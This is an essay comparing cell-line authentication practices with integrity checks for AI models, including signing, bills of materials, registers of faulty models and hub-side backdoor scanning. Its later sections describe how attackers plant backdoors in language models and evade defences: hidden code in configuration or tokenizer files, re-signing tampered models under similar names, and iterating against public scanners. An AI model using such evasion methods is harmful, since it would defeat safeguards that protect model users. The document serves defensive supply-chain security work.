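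According to DSMZ's *Mycoplasma detection and eradication*, almost 20% of the cultures it receives from other laboratories carry mycoplasma, so it quarantines each one until it has the test result. Every line it distributes has tested negative.

Souren and colleagues found that several cell banks and companies in China were distributing lines contaminated with HeLa, sometimes with misleading authentication reports. Their journal had accepted purchase invoices as proof of a cell line's identity and is now correcting papers it published on that basis.

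### Lists and warnings

Weiskirchen describes the three sheets of ICLAC's Register. The first lists lines with no authentic stock, so nobody should use them to represent the tissue on the label. The second lists lines that are false in some laboratories but genuine elsewhere, along with where to buy the genuine cells. ICLAC counts 48 such lines. The third contains lines that the committee once listed and later cleared. ICLAC records where someone reported each error but doesn't assign responsibility for it, which probably makes errors easier to report.

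Of the 216 false lines in manuscripts sent to Souren and colleagues' journal, only 126 (58%) were on record as false with no authentic stock. For most of the other 90, only a DNA test could have shown that the line was false. The 58% may be too high, because some lines may have been added to the record after the manuscripts arrived.

A list also doesn't help people who don't consult it. Ralston and Haskayne note that reputable suppliers openly describe the line WISH as HeLa, yet scientists still publish studies that use it to represent the amnion, a membrane around the fetus.

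Research resource identifiers (RRIDs) put warnings about cell lines where authors are likely to see them. An RRID is a code for one cell line, antibody or other material. According to *A decade of GigaScience*, 25 journals began asking authors for these codes in February 2014, and their editors insisted on a single website where authors could look them up. The site added cell lines in 2016, with a warning on each line that has a known problem.

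Babic, Capes-Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Incidences of problematic cell lines are lower in papers that use RRIDs*, compared papers with and without the codes. Their software found 305,161 cell-line names in open-access papers, of which 8.7% matched a line with a known problem. In 634 papers that gave RRIDs, the share was 3.3%, or 50 of 1,502 lines. The difference is smaller if only exact name matches count, because the 8.7% then falls to 5.1%.

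More careful authors might explain the difference, but stricter journals don't, because the journals in the RRID group had about the usual rate of problem lines in their papers overall. Some authors may also have copied a code from an earlier paper without seeing the warning, which would make the warning look less effective than it is. Authors often look up the codes when they write the paper, so a warning may lead them to leave out data from a false line after they have paid for the experiment.

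Most of the 50 remaining cases were harmless. Thirteen involved a line that is false only in some laboratories, and 11 of those 13 papers stated that the cells came directly from a stock centre. Babic and colleagues thought that about 10 of the 50 deserved a closer look.

### Funders and institutions

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required an authentication plan in most research grant applications since January 2016. The notice that introduced the rule, NIH (2015), requires applicants to describe briefly how they will confirm the identity of key materials such as cell lines, and to answer any questions from reviewers before they receive the grant. In its *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, last updated in April 2026, NIH instructs reviewers to assess the plan but not to let it affect the overall score.

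Souren and colleagues list NIH among the funders that require proof of authentication. But the NIH notice requires only a description of methods, so an applicant can comply without having tested anything. NIH gives no figures in either document on whether the plans have reduced the use of false cell lines.

Some institutions make testing easier by doing it themselves. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas has its own facility and requires its researchers to authenticate their lines every year. Souren and colleagues noticed that authors from institutions with such facilities authenticate their cells more often. They give no numbers, and an institution that builds a facility probably already cared about the problem. But with a local facility, researchers don't have to find a supplier, and someone nearby can help them interpret a mixed or hybrid profile.

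### A journal that checked the proof

Journals differ in whether they enforce their advice. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* used software to score the methods sections of papers from 0 to 10. *Nature* pressed its authors to follow a checklist in 2013 and 2014, and its average score rose by nearly two points over a few years. *PNAS* published several reports calling for more rigour, but its average rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019. These scores are indirect evidence about cell lines because they mostly reflect other practices, such as randomisation. In 2019, 71% of *eLife* papers with cell lines mentioned an identity or contamination test, the highest share in the study, compared with 34% at *Nature Communications*, which ranked fifteenth.

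The *International Journal of Cancer* goes further and examines the test results. Its editors first tried to recruit other leading journals in 2007, according to *The need for a worldwide consensus for cell line authentication* (Fusenig, Capes-Davis and colleagues, 2017). Few replied, and those that did considered the matter a job for reviewers and scientists. The journal went ahead alone. It recommended authentication in 2010, required it from 2011, and from 2012 returned papers that lacked valid documents.

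Souren and colleagues report on the journal's checks of 747 manuscripts, with data on 4,138 human lines, between July 2018 and June 2021. About 65% of the submissions arrived without valid documents. After asking for them, the editors had documents for 3,091 lines (75%). They checked these, looked up every line in the Cellosaurus database, and found that 5.2% of the 4,138 lines were false. Among stomach cancer lines, 25.4% were false.

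The true rate was probably higher, since the editors could usually detect an unlisted false line only if the authors supplied a test. If such lines were as common among the 1,047 undocumented lines as among the documented ones, the editors missed about 30.

They rejected 35 manuscripts (4.7%) for severe cell-line problems, including the six with plainly forged documents. Some authors had relabelled the peaks on DNA charts. Others sent invoices for lines that the supposed seller, ATCC, does not stock. A skilled forgery could have passed, so the true number may be higher. Paper mills, which are businesses that produce fake manuscripts, also reuse parts of genuine reports, and the journal now advises authors not to publish their raw charts.

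The checks seem to have worked inside the journal. Fusenig and colleagues found only two papers there between January 2010 and January 2016 whose titles or abstracts mentioned HBL-100, a known false line. Both were submitted before the rule, while use of the line in other journals rose steeply.

But most of the rejected data was published elsewhere. Souren and colleagues followed up 63 manuscripts with serious cell-line problems, whose authors had all been told what was wrong. Fifty later appeared in other journals, 45 of them with the false data. Thirty-two of those 45 used lines with no known authentic stock, so the authors could not have fixed the problem by buying genuine cells. In five cases, the authors had renamed the false line. Data-protection rules prevent the journal from telling other editors who these authors are.

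Other journals have since adopted authentication rules, though Souren and colleagues describe them as less strict. Weiskirchen, Almeida and Chaqour (2025) restated one journal's policy in *Cell line authentication and validation is a key requirement*. Until most journals check the documents, a rejected author can submit to one that doesn't.

### Signed models

The table pairs each cell-culture practice with its nearest counterpart for models.

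| For cells | For models | Faults it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's certificate | Signature and file hashes | A file altered after publication |
| Record of a line's origin | Verified parent and bill of materials | A missing or false ancestor |
| Register and RRID warnings | Register of faulty models, with warnings on their pages | Faults somebody has already reported |
| Quarantine at a cell bank, checks at a journal | Tests before a hub accepts a model | Faults the test can detect |
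| Funders' and institutions' rules | Legal duties on developers | Missing documentation |

To sign a model, a publisher lists the hash of every file in the release and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files are unchanged. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in April 2025, and the chip maker Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue.

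The list has to cover more than the weights. Nguyen and colleagues cite attacks that hide in a configuration file and run when someone loads the model, even though the model file is untouched. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, add that an attacker can tamper with the tokenizer.

If someone altered a signed Qwen model and uploaded it as the original, the signature check would fail. An attacker can get around this by publishing the altered model under a similar name and signing it with their own key. That signature is valid, so only a user who knows which key to expect will notice the difference.

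A signature shows who published a file, but not whether the file is clean. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned web pages will sign the finished model in good faith, and every exact copy will pass the check. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore recommend signatures to protect against tampering with released files. They recommend backdoor detection and secure training systems to protect against faults that a model learns in pretraining.

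Signatures help only if someone checks them. Loading software could do this automatically and refuse files that fail.

### Verified parents and bills of materials

Fine-tuning changes a model's hash, so a signature on the new model doesn't connect it to its parent. A hub could check an uploader's declared parent by comparing the two models' weights once per upload. With the limit of 0.001 discussed earlier, about one false claim in a thousand would pass.

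The easiest way to evade this check is to declare no parent. The hub would then have to compare the model with every known base. With a thousand bases, the same limit would produce about one false match for each original model. The hub could use a much stricter limit, because the related pairs in Zhu and colleagues' tests had extremely small p-values. The comparison would still not reveal a distilled model's teacher.

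A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of everything that went into a product. For a model, it lists the parent models, datasets and software, each with its exact version. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and datasets.

In *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which medical models depended on PLIP, a model that links pathology images with text and whose training data included images from LAION-5B. They had to read papers and model cards for more than 60 hours to identify four. Each model they examined took at least two hours. At that speed, one full-time worker would need about 150 years to check the Qwen derivatives that were on Hugging Face in August 2026.

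Wang and colleagues propose a shared collection of records that software can search to automatically warn the owners of every affected model. Their public collection had just over 50 records in 2024. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang still listed the integrity of the model supply chain as an open problem in June 2026.

Such warnings would often be false alarms. PLIP's developers used only 32,000 images from LAION-5B. If those images had been picked at random, the chance of including at least one of the suspected abuse images would be between 1% and 2%, based on the published counts. A bill of materials would correctly list LAION-5B as a dependency of all four medical models, but the illegal images probably never reached any of them. A bill of materials can show which models to test first, but it doesn't replace the testing.

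An attacker can leave an ingredient off the list, and an honest developer may not know about it, as the ModSleuth audit showed.

### Registers of faulty models

Insights DB, Protect AI's database of flagged models, is the nearest thing to ICLAC's Register, and Hugging Face has integrated its reports. But an automated scanner fills the database, whereas ICLAC reviews the evidence for each cell line. The database also leaves out learned backdoors.

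Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the 16,977 flagged models, or 22%, in the code of at least one public project. Some of that code may be older than the flag, so the figure doesn't show that developers ignore the warnings. A comparison like Babic and colleagues', between projects whose developers saw a warning and those whose developers didn't, would be more informative.

ICLAC's three sheets would suit a register of learned faults well. The first would list models with no clean version, such as a base poisoned during pretraining. The second would list models that have a clean original, such as a tampered re-upload, and give the original's hash. The third would list models wrongly reported as faulty. This sheet would matter more for models than for cells, because backdoor scanners raise false alarms and a company might report a rival's model in bad faith.

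### Tests before a hub accepts a model

Hugging Face already has outside companies scan models for malicious code. Protect AI alone had run four million scans by April 2025. These scans work more like a warning label than like DSMZ's quarantine, because a flagged model can remain available. Five projects shipped the flagged sentiment classifier in Nguyen and colleagues' study inside ready-to-run software packages.

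A hub could hold each new model until it passes a backdoor scan, but current scanners are not accurate enough to justify automatic rejection. Even at an optimistic false-alarm rate of 1%, Hugging Face would wrongly stop about two new Qwen derivatives a day, and someone would have to investigate each one.

The more serious weakness is that if the scanner is public, an attacker can run it privately and keep changing the model until it passes. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which carefully hidden malicious code got past PickleScan, a widely used file scanner. A hub could keep some of its tests secret, much as the cancer journal discourages authors from publishing charts that forgers could reuse. An attacker might also upload a clean model and replace the file once it is approved, so the hub would have to scan every new version.

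The journal's experience also suggests that a hub shouldn't rely on test reports from uploaders. Some authors forged documents to get a paper published, and someone planting a backdoor has at least as much reason to lie. The hub would need to run the tests itself or get the results directly from an independent laboratory.

If one hub tests strictly, faulty models could move to another, just as papers went elsewhere because of the journal's checks and models deleted from Civitai moved to Hugging Face. Hubs could limit this by sharing the hashes of rejected files. The hashes contain no personal data, but a trivial change to a file would be enough to avoid a match.

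### Legal duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document how they built the model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

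A developer who modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 suggest treating the developer as a provider when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

Very few derivatives would reach that threshold. If computing power is roughly proportional to tokens, another developer could repeat Olmo 3's whole instruction training more than 40 times and still stay below a third.

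The threshold is also a poor measure of danger, because Zhan and colleagues' agents and the fine-tunes in Li and colleagues' tests acquired backdoors from far less training. An attacker who fine-tunes a popular model and uploads it would normally not have to provide documentation under this rule, and could falsify it anyway.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open models often pass through many developers in different countries, which gives more people a chance to introduce a fault and makes it harder to say who is responsible. Documentation duties are most useful against honest neglect, because a company that must describe its model has a reason to find out where it came from.

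### Cost, power and small developers

Cost is the most common objection to mandatory checks. The cancer journal's staff spent about 240 extra hours handling returned papers over the first three years, and the editors who read the documents spent additional time. Ralston and Haskayne cite an estimate that authentication returns more than 3,200% of its cost over five years, but they work for companies that sell such tests, and any such estimate depends on the assumed cost of a wasted experiment. The objection is weak for checking a model's signature, which takes a computer seconds or minutes, but much stronger for scanning every derivative for backdoors.

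A second objection is that admission tests would give hubs too much power. A hub that can block a model for safety reasons could also block it to please a government or hurt a competitor, and with one dominant hub a developer would have few alternatives. Biologists have partly avoided this problem by dividing the work. A volunteer committee decides which lines are false, Cellosaurus and the RRID site display its findings, and journals choose how to respond. Similarly, an independent body could keep a register for models, publish its evidence and hear appeals. Hubs would display its warnings and remove only models with a confirmed fault. Some faulty models would stay in circulation, but wrongful bans are also a serious risk until scanners improve.

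Small developers could find the checks hardest to meet. Among papers that the cancer journal returned between 2011 and 2013, authors in Europe resubmitted 71% and authors in Asia 49%. Fusenig and colleagues suggest that some authors misunderstood the rules or couldn't get a certificate in English, and they acknowledge that laboratories with less money struggled to arrange tests. They also argue that the journal lost no papers worth accepting, because resubmitted papers had a slightly higher acceptance rate than papers in general. But that rate doesn't measure the quality of the papers that were never resubmitted.

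A hub could spare small developers most of this burden by running the tests itself, as institutions with their own facilities do for their researchers. It already holds the files, so the uploader would only have to name the parent model and the training data. The hub could ask for more once other people start building on the model. A student's fine-tune would need little more than a file scan while it had no descendants, and the hub would pay for a full test if it had a hundred.
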